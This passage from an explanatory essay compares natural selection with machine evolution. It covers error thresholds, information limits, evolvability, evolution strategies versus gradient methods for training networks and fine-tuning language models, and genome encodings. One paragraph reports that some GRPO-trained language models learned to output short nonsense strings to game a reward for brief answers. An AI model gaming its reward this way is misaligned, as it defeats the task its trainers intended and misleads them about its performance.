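With a twofold advantage and one error in 10,000 letters, the maximum length is about 6,900 letters. A tenfold advantage raises it only to 23,000, because the maximum grows with the logarithm of the advantage. Copying ten times as accurately raises it to 69,000. RNA viruses are roughly in this range. They make between one error in 1,000 letters and one in 100,000, according to *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation between Viral Fitness and Cell Killing Capacity*, and *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* puts most of their genomes at 2,000 to 25,000 letters. The first replicating molecules presumably copied themselves much less accurately, so it is unclear how they grew long enough to encode error-correcting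 machinery.

The formula isn't a universal limit, though. Eigen derived it for a landscape with a single peak, where one sequence is good and all the others are equally bad. Palpal-latoco and Vega (2026), in *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics*, point out that many other landscapes have no threshold. The human genome also seems to exceed the limit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the mammalian error rate as about one in 100 million letters per generation. At that rate, with a twofold advantage, the formula allows 69 million letters, yet selection preserves at least 7% of the human genome, or some 200 million letters. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) identifies two things that can relax the limit: recombination, in which offspring mix the genes of two parents, and epistasis, in which the effect of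 one gene depends on others.

For evolution on computers, the threshold matters mostly as a reason not to set the mutation rate too high. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the programmer chooses u. The programmer can also copy the best candidate unmutated into every generation, so that the population can't lose it.

### Survival of the flattest

A high mutation rate can also change which genotype wins. If most mutations to the fittest genotype greatly reduce its fitness, then at a high enough mutation rate its population grows more slowly overall than that of a less fit genotype whose mutants are nearly as good as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because, on a landscape where height represents fitness and similar genotypes are close together, the winning population is on a broad, low hill instead of a tall, narrow peak.

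Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population on a bell-shaped peak. If genotypes vary in d directions, it is

λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f is the height of the peak and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. Take two directions, a peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation, and a hill of height 1 that is ten times as wide. The peak's growth rate is 0.76 and the hill's is 0.90, so the hill wins. If mutations are a tenth of that size, the figures become 1.81 and 0.99, and the peak wins easily.

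Sanjuán and colleagues found this reversal in 2007 with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They compared a population that replicated faster with one that tolerated mutations better. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the more tolerant one won when they added chemicals that cause mutations. This is good evidence that the effect is real, though it appeared only when the mutation rate was artificially raised. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* describes related oddities, including defective dengue viruses that stay common in patients for long periods.

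High mutation rates don't always lead to flat populations. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2014), in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated RNA molecules that could interact with one another and so create their own ecology. They expected a flat population but got a steep one, built around a single master sequence. Many of its mutants couldn't replicate but helped sustain the whole system. So whether a mutation is harmful may depend on what the rest of the population is doing.

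### Bits per generation

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay tried to calculate how fast a species acquires useful information. In his model, which he called crude, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives.

Suppose that a population reproduces without sex, about half of each parent's bits are good, and every child gets one random mutation. Half the children gain a good bit and half lose one, so keeping the better half gains one good bit per generation. Progress slows as good bits accumulate, because a random mutation becomes more likely to flip a good bit than a bad one.

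Sex lets selection accumulate useful information much faster. Random genomes of 10,000 bits have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 40. An asexual population can't repeat this for long, since it soon consists of near-copies of a few good genomes. But recombination shuffles the survivors' good bits into new combinations, so their children vary almost as much as the previous generation did, and selection can produce another large gain. For a genome of G bits, the gain is on the order of √G per generation. With 100 million bits, that is thousands of good bits per generation, compared with one without sex.

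Robert Worden, who had argued in 1995 for a limit of around one bit with or without sex, thinks this is badly wrong. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) disputes the assumption that the effects of genes add up. Many processes in a cell are chains of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the whole chain fails. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. MacKay also tried a version in which pairs of genes interact and got much the same result, but Worden says this is still too close to addition.

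Both seem to be partly right. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, based on studies that compare genomes across many people. Adding up the genes' effects is a fair approximation for selection among variants of that kind, but a poor one for building a new organ, where several parts have to fit together before any is useful.

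Worden also objects to the way MacKay counts information. In the first round of the example above, the average genome gains 40 good bits, but the share of good bits at each position rises only from 50% to 50.4%. By the standard measure, which counts the reduction in uncertainty, that gain is about half a bit for the entire genome. The choice of measure matters less over a complete run, because the population gets all 10,000 bits right within a few hundred generations, which averages tens of bits per generation.

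Worden's limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple, so four offspring allow one bit and eight allow two. At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, the two million years in which the human brain grew so much would have added at most 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes, for the brain, the immune system and everything else combined. Worden concludes that human brains contain very little new design compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. This does not mean the last stretch of human evolution would be easy to repeat, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find.

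Hledík and colleagues prove a more general and much looser limit. The information a population gains in a generation can't exceed the population's size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it (and by two if selection acts on both parents). If the better half of an asexual population has all the offspring, that measure is one bit, so a population of a million could in principle gain a million bits per generation. The older limits were stricter because they ignored chance. If only the carriers of a new mutation can breed, the mutation takes over in one generation, but the loss of offspring is very large. Weak selection only raises the odds of a change that could have happened by chance, and for the same loss of offspring it can gain up to N times as much information, where N is the population size. Actual gains can be far below the limit, as they were in some of the simulations.

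An engineer using selection can gain at most about one bit of useful information per candidate scored, if the better half reproduces asexually. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give a naive estimate of 49 megabytes for the human genome, counting only the parts that selection preserves. That is about 400 million bits, which would take at least 400 million scorings to accumulate, far fewer than the 10²¹ creatures in Cotra's estimate. The information limit is therefore not much of an obstacle, but it is difficult to get anywhere near one useful bit per scoring.

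Peck and Waxman themselves distrust the 49 megabytes, because the figure ignores epistasis, the interaction between genes. They illustrate this with the NK model, a standard method for generating artificial fitness landscapes. If genes don't interact, a population that starts from a random genome of 5 million letters changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every letter affects every other, the population stops after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further single change would make the genome worse, so selection now preserves all 5 million letters, even though nearly all of them are still random. Real genomes are somewhere between these two cases.

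### Landscapes that take too long to climb

Computer scientists judge a search by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, n. Polynomial growth is usually manageable. If the time grows as n², for example, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps.

Leslie Valiant applied this standard to natural selection in *Evolvability* (2009), using the title word in a narrower sense than biologists do. In his model, every combination of conditions has an ideal response, such as which genes a cell should switch on when it meets certain chemicals. A genotype's fitness is how closely its responses match the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions it meets. A class of behaviours is evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection gets very close to whichever behaviour in the class is ideal, with a population size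 and a number of generations that grow only polynomially.

In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), which followed an earlier version of Valiant's work, Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability in Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted form of learning. The learner can make a guess and find out roughly how well it agrees with the right answer on average, but it never sees individual examples.

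Parity problems show how much this restriction matters. Suppose an organism should respond when an odd number of certain switches are on, and it must discover which of 100 switches count. If all settings of the switches are equally common, a genotype with one switch wrong gives the right response exactly half the time, the same as a genotype with fifty wrong. Selection therefore can't favor one wrong genotype over another, and the correct set has to turn up by chance from about 10³⁰ possibilities. A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem with simple algebra from little more than a hundred of them.

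Feldman also showed that if the mix of conditions is fixed, anything a learner can work out from statistical averages is evolvable. But the result only guarantees that some mutation scheme would work, and the one in the proof more or less writes a learning algorithm into the genotype. DNA may have nothing similar. The impossibility results are firmer because they cover every mutation scheme in the model, but they apply to whole classes of behaviour, and nobody has shown that intelligence belongs to a hard one. Even if it does, selection may not need to produce the hard behaviour directly. It favoured brains that learn from individual examples during their lifetimes, and people can now solve parity problems with pencil and paper, although selection surely never favoured that skill itself.

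In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev proved that a population can fail to reach even a local peak quickly, although biologists often assume that it will. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve, even if there are better ones elsewhere. Some landscapes have only one peak and an uphill path to it from everywhere, but a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time can follow a path whose length grows exponentially with the length of the genome. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can reliably find even a local peak in polynomial time, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true.

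Kaznatcheev proved that such landscapes exist but left the question of how common they are to experiment. Evolution can still succeed on a hard landscape, because fitness can keep rising for an extremely long time without reaching a peak, and human intelligence doesn't have to be a peak. His result gives more reason to doubt that evolution has found the best design than to doubt that it can find a good one.

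Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied how long a population takes to find a gene with a new function in *The time scale of evolutionary innovation* (2014). On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the gene's length, even if there are many suitable genes and each is surrounded by a broad slope of rising fitness. A random sequence differs from any given target at about three quarters of its letters, so it usually starts far from any slope, where selection can't guide it. As with the hard steps in Earth's history, a long expected time doesn't rule out one lucky success.

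They also found a process that can shorten the search, which they call regeneration. Cells often duplicate genes by accident, and the spare copy can mutate while the original keeps working. If the original is only a few letters away from something useful, each new duplicate is another attempt from a nearby starting point, and the expected time becomes polynomial. There are about 10⁶⁰² possible genes of 1,000 letters, but only 4.5 billion of them differ from a given gene at exactly three letters. A large population of bacteria could try that many fairly quickly. An engineer can likewise start every attempt from a program that nearly works, but nobody knows how close a program has to be to general intelligence for this to succeed.

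## Evolution and gradient descent as ways to train neural networks

Neural networks are useful for comparing selection with gradient descent because engineers can train the same network both ways. Most of the recent comparisons use evolution strategies.

### One update, step by step

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version of the method. Call the network's parameters θ, which is just a long list of numbers. One update goes like this:

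1. Make n copies of the network. For copy i, draw a list of random numbers εᵢ, one for each parameter, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Add σεᵢ to the copy's parameters, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the mutations.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its score, Fᵢ.
4. Average the lists of random numbers, weighting each by its copy's score, and move the original network a small step in that direction.

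As a formula, with α for the size of the step,

new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Take the earlier example of a single parameter w with error (w − 3)², which gradient descent moved from 1 to 1.4. Let the score be minus the error, let σ be 0.1, and make two copies with random numbers +1 and −1. The copies are at 1.1 and 0.9, and they score −3.61 and −4.41. The weighted sum is −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.8, and dividing it by nσ = 0.2 gives 4, exactly the slope. A step of one tenth of that takes w to 1.4 again. (Salimans and colleagues also used opposite pairs, because whatever the two scores have in common cancels out.)

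The methods differ much more when there are many parameters. Running a network with a million parameters once still gives a single score. Gradient descent uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's calculation and gives a derivative for every parameter. According to Salimans and colleagues, leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so getting all million derivatives takes about as much computation as running the network three times. Testing the parameters one at a time would take at least a million runs.

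### Noise and effective dimension

Suppose a network has 100 parameters but only the first affects the score, with a slope of 1. The true gradient is then a 1 followed by 99 zeros. Suppose also that the method scores one opposite pair of copies and, for simplicity, that every random number is +1 or −1. Comparing the two scores shows whether the changes helped overall, but not which of the 100 was responsible, so the method gives them all equal credit. Its estimate is correct for the first parameter, at 1, but is randomly +1 or −1 for each of the other 99, where it should be 0. The error has length √99, about ten times the length of the true gradient.

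With more pairs, the false credits start to cancel. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that for random numbers from a bell curve, the expected squared error is

(d + 1)/N × (length of the gradient)²

where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of pairs. This assumes that the score changes in a straight line over the size of the mutations. Getting the noise down to the size of the signal takes about as many pairs as there are parameters. With a billion parameters and 30 pairs, the noise is about 5,800 times as long as the gradient.

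In the example, all 99 errors are in parameters that don't affect the score, so the update still improves the first parameter and does no harm by changing the others. The same is true with numbers drawn from a bell curve. With 30 pairs, the part of the estimate that lies along the true gradient is typically wrong by only about a quarter, and the rest of the error is spread thinly over a billion other directions. The number that matters is therefore the effective dimension, which is roughly how many independent directions of change affect the score.

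Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that receives every input twice, with a separate parameter for each copy. This doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. An evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if the engineer halves the step size and divides σ by √2. (They write that σ should be divided by two, which looks like a slip.) They also got slightly better results on Atari games with a larger network than with a smaller one.

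Engineers put up with the noise partly because evolution strategies don't need the score to have a slope. Suppose the score is 1 if w is above 3 and 0 otherwise. At w = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change w. But with σ = 1, about 16% of the copies made at w = 2 land above 3, compared with 18% of those made at w = 2.1. The average score of the copies rises smoothly as w increases, and the method moves w in the direction that raises this average. This only works if some copies score 1. At w = −5, practically all of them score 0, so w stays where it is.

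### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Gradient methods lose some of their advantage there because they can't backpropagate through an Atari game. Instead, they try random actions and make the ones that led to high scores more likely, which gives an estimate of the gradient that is noisy, as it is in evolution strategies.

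The OpenAI team used evolution strategies to train networks on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each. They compared the results with published results for A3C, a gradient-based method that had used 320 million frames and a day of training. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They used more frames than A3C but needed about the same amount of computation, because they skip backpropagation. Training took an hour because it ran in parallel on 720 processor cores.

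The work was easy to divide among machines because they hardly had to communicate. Each machine had the random seeds of all the others, so it could regenerate their mutations and needed to receive only their scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 80 such machines. Some runs produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with the gradient method they used for comparison.

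The disadvantage was that evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much data as A3C to match it on most of the Atari games. On the simulated robots, they needed about seven or eight times as much data as a gradient method for hopping and two-legged walking, but less than a third as much for swimming. The networks for the robots were also tiny, with two layers of 64 units.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Neuroevolution* that evolution strategies are a gradient method, since they estimate a slope and follow it. To test whether evolution could work without gradients, they used a plain genetic algorithm on a network with over four million parameters. Each generation had about a thousand networks. The best ones became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with random noise added to every parameter, without crossover or averaging. The ten leading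 candidates each played 30 extra games to check that the winner wasn't just lucky, and the best network passed unchanged into the next generation.

On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN (another gradient-based method) each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best score on four. A run of the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with four days for A3C and seven to ten for DQN, although DQN's published results used a fifth as many frames. The networks can also be stored compactly. Each is a random starting network plus a series of random mutations, so a network with four million parameters can be rebuilt from a list of random seeds that takes up a few thousand bytes.

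As a control, Such and colleagues generated random networks and kept the best. This random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, evolution strategies on three, and A3C on six. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before it had accumulated any improvements. A good score on some of these games was therefore weak evidence that a method could find difficult solutions, and better evidence that gradient methods could get stuck where a crude search didn't.

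### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution to fine-tune seven large language models that gradient descent had already trained. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the noise formula suggests that evolution is very poorly suited to models that large. Evolution changed all of each model's parameters, with only 30 copies per step and 500 steps. To save memory, the program added the noise one layer at a time and later regenerated it from its seed to subtract it.

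The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target using given numbers, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common gradient-based method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies scored highest on all seven models with the same number of evaluations. They raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best gradient-based run.

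Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols unless the reward included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues think the method avoids the problem because it improves the average score of many nearby networks, so a trick that works only at one precise setting gains little, much as in survival of the flattest. That may be right, but they trained on only two questions and tested on eight.

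Thirty copies is a small population, and larger ones were impractical because every copy needed its own version of every weight. Graphics processors (GPUs) work fastest when many inputs share the same weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this with a method called EGGROLL. It builds the mutation of a weight matrix W from one column of random numbers, a, and one row, bᵀ. If x is the input to that layer, the mutated layer computes

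(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

All the copies use the same W, and each adds its own correction, which takes little computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a mutation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it, about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with large populations.

A mutation of this kind can change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the update averages many mutations, so it isn't restricted in the same way. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a matrix of this size, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate. It also slightly changes the average direction of the update. They construct a score function on which the method moves away from the best solution, though this depends on mutations large enough for the score to curve in complicated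 ways. If the score is a quadratic function of the parameters, the average direction is exactly right.

Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL mainly on RWKV-7, a family of language models that need relatively little memory for each answer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version, one GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. In the same time on the same hardware, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter version for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, which raised its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 7% to 33%. GRPO needed too much memory to be compared at this size. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

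### Replications and forgetting

The first replication was less favourable to evolution. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe evolution as within 3 or 4 percentage points of GRPO, which is true of seven comparisons, but in the eighth, on Countdown with one of the models, the gap was 22 points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and found that evolution beat GRPO on all four of their tasks after 300 steps.

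All these groups used Countdown, so it is possible to put their results side by side:

| Model | Study | Copies per step | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 30 | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 30 | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 30 | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 30 | 15.2% | 37.6% |
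| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | Sarkar and colleagues | up to 1,024 | 35% | 23% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Hoy and colleagues | 30 | 78.6% | 74.5% |

The studies disagree most about GRPO, which reached 14.8% in one and 56.4% in the other on the same Qwen model. They measured accuracy somewhat differently (Abdi and colleagues report the peak), but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. GRPO is sensitive to its settings, and Qiu and colleagues tried only four combinations for each model. So the large margins they found for evolution probably reflect the difficulty of setting up GRPO more than the strength of evolution. The two methods seem roughly comparable for small models on short tasks.

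They change the model in very different ways, though. After training on one task, Hoy and colleagues found that evolution had moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had. Their explanation is that a parameter that doesn't affect the score still moves at every step, by α times the average of N random numbers. Over T steps and d such parameters, this random walk covers a squared distance of

α² × d × T / N

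With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO's distances were 1.0 and 1.8. Nearly all the movement under evolution was random drift, and the useful part was too small to noticeably change the total.

This drift can do some harm, because parameters that don't matter for Countdown may matter for something else. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% as evolution trained it on four tasks in turn, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. But the model's score for following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on a test of common sense that continued after the model had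 stopped improving at Countdown.

The formula implies that stopping earlier reduces the drift, and Hoy and colleagues did get more stable results with 100 steps than with 300. With the same step size and number of steps, a hundred times as many copies should cut the drift to a tenth, and EGGROLL makes populations of that size practical. Better estimators would also help. Kaya and Hashemi replaced EGGROLL's opposite pairs with single copies and compared each copy's score with the average of the others. With the same amount of computation, this halved the squared error and gave statistically significant gains over EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

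All these language models had learned most of what they knew from gradient descent before evolution started, so each attempt began close to something useful, as it does with gene duplication. This probably also explains why 30 copies are enough. Hoy and colleagues cite evidence that only a few directions matter much during fine-tuning, and their own results support this. Each mutation moved a copy about 95 units from its parent, much further than GRPO moved the model during all of training, yet the copies worked well enough for their scores to be informative.

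### Where evolution competes

Evolution is most useful when backpropagation can't be used at all. Sarkar and colleagues rounded the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers, which left it unable to solve any school mathematics problems. Training the integer weights directly with EGGROLL, an evolutionary method, restored some of its ability. Evolution has the same advantage for systems that combine a neural network with ordinary software, and for searches over network designs or program code.

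Evolution strategies also suit long tasks with a single reward at the end. Gradient-based reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every action, so in an episode of a thousand actions it has to divide the credit for one score among a thousand choices. The variance of its gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, unless the engineer adds shortcuts that can bias the estimate. An evolution strategy makes all its random choices before the episode begins, so the variance doesn't grow with the episode's length. Training a language model to reason poses much the same problem when the model writes thousands of words before receiving a single right-or-wrong mark.

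The other condition is that many candidates can be evaluated quickly and in parallel. Evolution can use thousands of processors that exchange almost nothing but scores, so it's acceptable for it to need ten times as much experience if a fast simulator provides it. This is much less acceptable for a physical robot, or for any task where each attempt takes a day.

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next piece of text, has none of these features. The network is differentiable, and the text supplies the right answer at every position. Backpropagation uses all those answers to compute a derivative for each parameter, while an evolution strategy reduces them to one score per copy of the network.

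Sarkar and colleagues tried pre-training with evolution on a very small scale. Their network had six layers, each 256 units wide, used only 8-bit integers, and learned to predict text one character at a time. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the network's error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width that they trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size, but evolution used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

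Evolution's lower error is impressive, but the comparison isn't clean. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of the improved versions that developers normally use. Both were also poor language models by current standards. The experiment still suggests that evolution can get more out of a fixed amount of data when computation is almost free. But computation is very expensive in frontier training, and the population would probably have to grow with the model. A transformer of that shape has about 5 million weights, so the largest population was about a fifth of that number. At the same ratio, a model with 100 billion weights would need more than 20 billion copies at every step. A low effective dimension could reduce the number of copies, as it does in fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that the effective dimension is low for a network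 trained from scratch.

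## How a genome's encoding decides what can evolve

Nearly all the networks in the last section had one gene for every weight. An encoding can be much more compact, and the choice of encoding often determines whether selection makes progress.

A variation on the five-bit search shows why. Suppose the target is 16, and a number scores higher the closer it is to 16. In ordinary binary, 15 is 01111. Flipping one bit turns it into 14, 13, 11, 7 or 31, which are all further from 16, so the search gets stuck at 15. Reaching 16, or 10000, would take five flips at once. Gray code is another binary encoding, in which neighbouring numbers always differ by one bit. It writes 15 as 01000 and 16 as 11000, so a single mutation is enough. The scoring, the mutation rate and the selection are the same in both cases.

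### Counting genes

For example, a network might have a row of 16 light sensors and a row of 16 output neurons, with a possible connection from every sensor to every output. Each output should respond when its own sensor receives more light than the sensors next to it. For simplicity, each connection is positive, negative or absent. In a good design, each output has a positive connection from its own sensor, negative connections from the adjacent sensors, and none from the rest.

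For a network with 16 sensors and 16 outputs, a direct encoding has one gene per connection, or 256 genes. If each gene can take three values, there are about 10¹²² possible networks, and evolution has to find the same small pattern 16 times, once for each output. An indirect encoding describes a rule that development applies repeatedly. Here the rule needs only three genes: one for the sensor in the same position as the output, one for adjacent sensors and one for all the others. This allows only 27 possible networks, including the right one. The rule would still need only three genes for a thousand sensors and a thousand outputs, while a direct encoding would need a million.

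The rule can't encode exceptions, though. If one sensor is dead, its output might work better when connected to the neighboring sensor. A couple of mutations can make that change in a direct encoding, but no setting of the three genes can produce it. A mutation to the rule also affects all 16 outputs at once, so a bad one does much more damage.

Hannun points out that every organism encodes its phenotype indirectly, in DNA, and expects direct encodings to work poorly for very complex phenotypes. He also cites early work on neural networks in which an indirect encoding solved harder problems than a direct one, and solved them much faster.

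One of the best-known direct encodings is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very simple networks, and mutations add neurons and connections. Each new connection gene gets a serial number, so crossover can line up matching genes from parents with different structures. Networks compete mainly with similar networks, which gives a new structure time to become useful before it has to compete with established ones.

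HyperNEAT (2009) made the encoding indirect. It uses NEAT to evolve a small network that takes the positions of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running the small network on every pair of neurons produces the larger one. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) lists such "pattern producing networks" among several ways to describe a large network with a small genome.

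### Is computer code too brittle to evolve?

Ordinary programs often still pass their tests after a random mutation, although one wrong character can stop a program from running. The ecologist Thomas Ray designed a special instruction set for Tierra, his digital ecosystem of the early 1990s, because he worried that ordinary code was too brittle for random mutation. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) measured this brittleness by randomly copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code in 22 working programs, from short sorting routines to widely used software. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

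Poor tests could produce the same result, because a test can't detect damage to something it doesn't check. Schulte and colleagues therefore mutated only code that the tests actually ran. For four sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction, the average was still 26.7%. They also checked 35 altered versions of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve changed only the spacing of the output, and ten changed internal values that had no effect on the answer.

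A mutation is neutral if it makes no difference to fitness. A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations, so a population can move through it without getting worse. If 36.8% of mutations to a program are neutral and their effects are independent, making ten random mutations at once leaves the program working about one time in 22,000. Accumulating ten neutral mutations one at a time, discarding each failure, takes about 27 attempts.

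Schulte and colleagues did this with a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code. They produced 100 variants that still passed the tests, each 250 edits from the original. The variants also became more tolerant of mutation the further they got from the original, much as in survival of the flattest.

Each position in a neutral network has different mutations one step away, and some of those may be improvements. To test this, Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, judging neutrality with tests that didn't detect the bugs. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reports that several neutral mutations could combine to make a program pass an additional test.

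*Software is Not Fragile* reports that up to 89% of the mutants that compiled ran without error, an even higher figure. This standard is weaker, because a program can run without error and still give the wrong answer. But a few of the mutants were improvements.

Many random changes therefore leave a program working. But these experiments all started with working code that people had written, and neutral mutations don't help until there is something worth preserving.

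### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues started with empty programs and tried to evolve complete learning algorithms. Each program had one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions, and one that adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. The programs were built from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, with no calculus. At each step, the search typically picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, mutated the copy, and removed the oldest program in the population.

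Even on a simple linear prediction problem, where Real and colleagues restricted the search to operations that a solution needed, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

In another experiment, the programs had to imitate neural networks with random weights. When each program had to learn many such networks, evolution produced a two-layer neural network and the backpropagation code to train it. Real and colleagues made this result more likely by allowing only the operations found in such a network and fixing the number of instructions in each part.

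The main search had far fewer restrictions. It allowed 58 operations for predicting and learning, and ran on 10,000 ordinary processor cores, or 1.2 million core-hours over the usual five days. The task was to tell apart two kinds of tiny image, such as cats and aeroplanes. The best evolved algorithm was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network designed by people. It had evolved several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

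Neutral mutations occurred here too. The search detected programs that behaved identically and reused their scores, which made it four times as fast. It kept the duplicates in the population because they might behave differently after another mutation.

A two-layer network was a weak baseline even in 2020, and the encoding made it hard to do much better. Programs had no loops or function calls, so each layer of a deeper network would have had to evolve separately, as each of the 16 outputs did under the direct encoding. The encoding also couldn't represent convolution, a standard method in image recognition that applies the same small filter across a whole image. (The three-gene rule for the light sensors is a simple convolution.) A better encoding might therefore improve this kind of search more than adding processors would.

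### Solutions that fit one chip

Some of the evolved algorithms in *AutoML-Zero* relied on coincidences. One kind calculated its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from the length of a particular list of numbers. That length happened to be close to a good learning rate on the tasks used in the search, but not on images with more pixels. Real and colleagues had to find such lines of code by hand and replace them.

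In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to distinguish a low tone from a high one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. Each genotype was a string of bits that configured 100 cells of the chip, and Thompson scored each candidate by loading it onto the real chip. After a few thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly without a clock, which engineers normally use to synchronize the parts of a digital circuit.

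Some cells were not connected to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They presumably affected the other cells through stray electrical effects that chip designers try to ignore. The circuit also performed worse when the same bits were loaded onto a different part of the chip.

The physical chip was part of the encoding in this experiment because it turned the bits into a working circuit. No two chips are exactly alike, so moving the genotype to another chip slightly changed the encoding. A simulation with idealized components would have produced a more portable circuit, but selection could never have found this one there. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, which favoured designs that didn't depend on the quirks of one chip.

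### The genomic bottleneck

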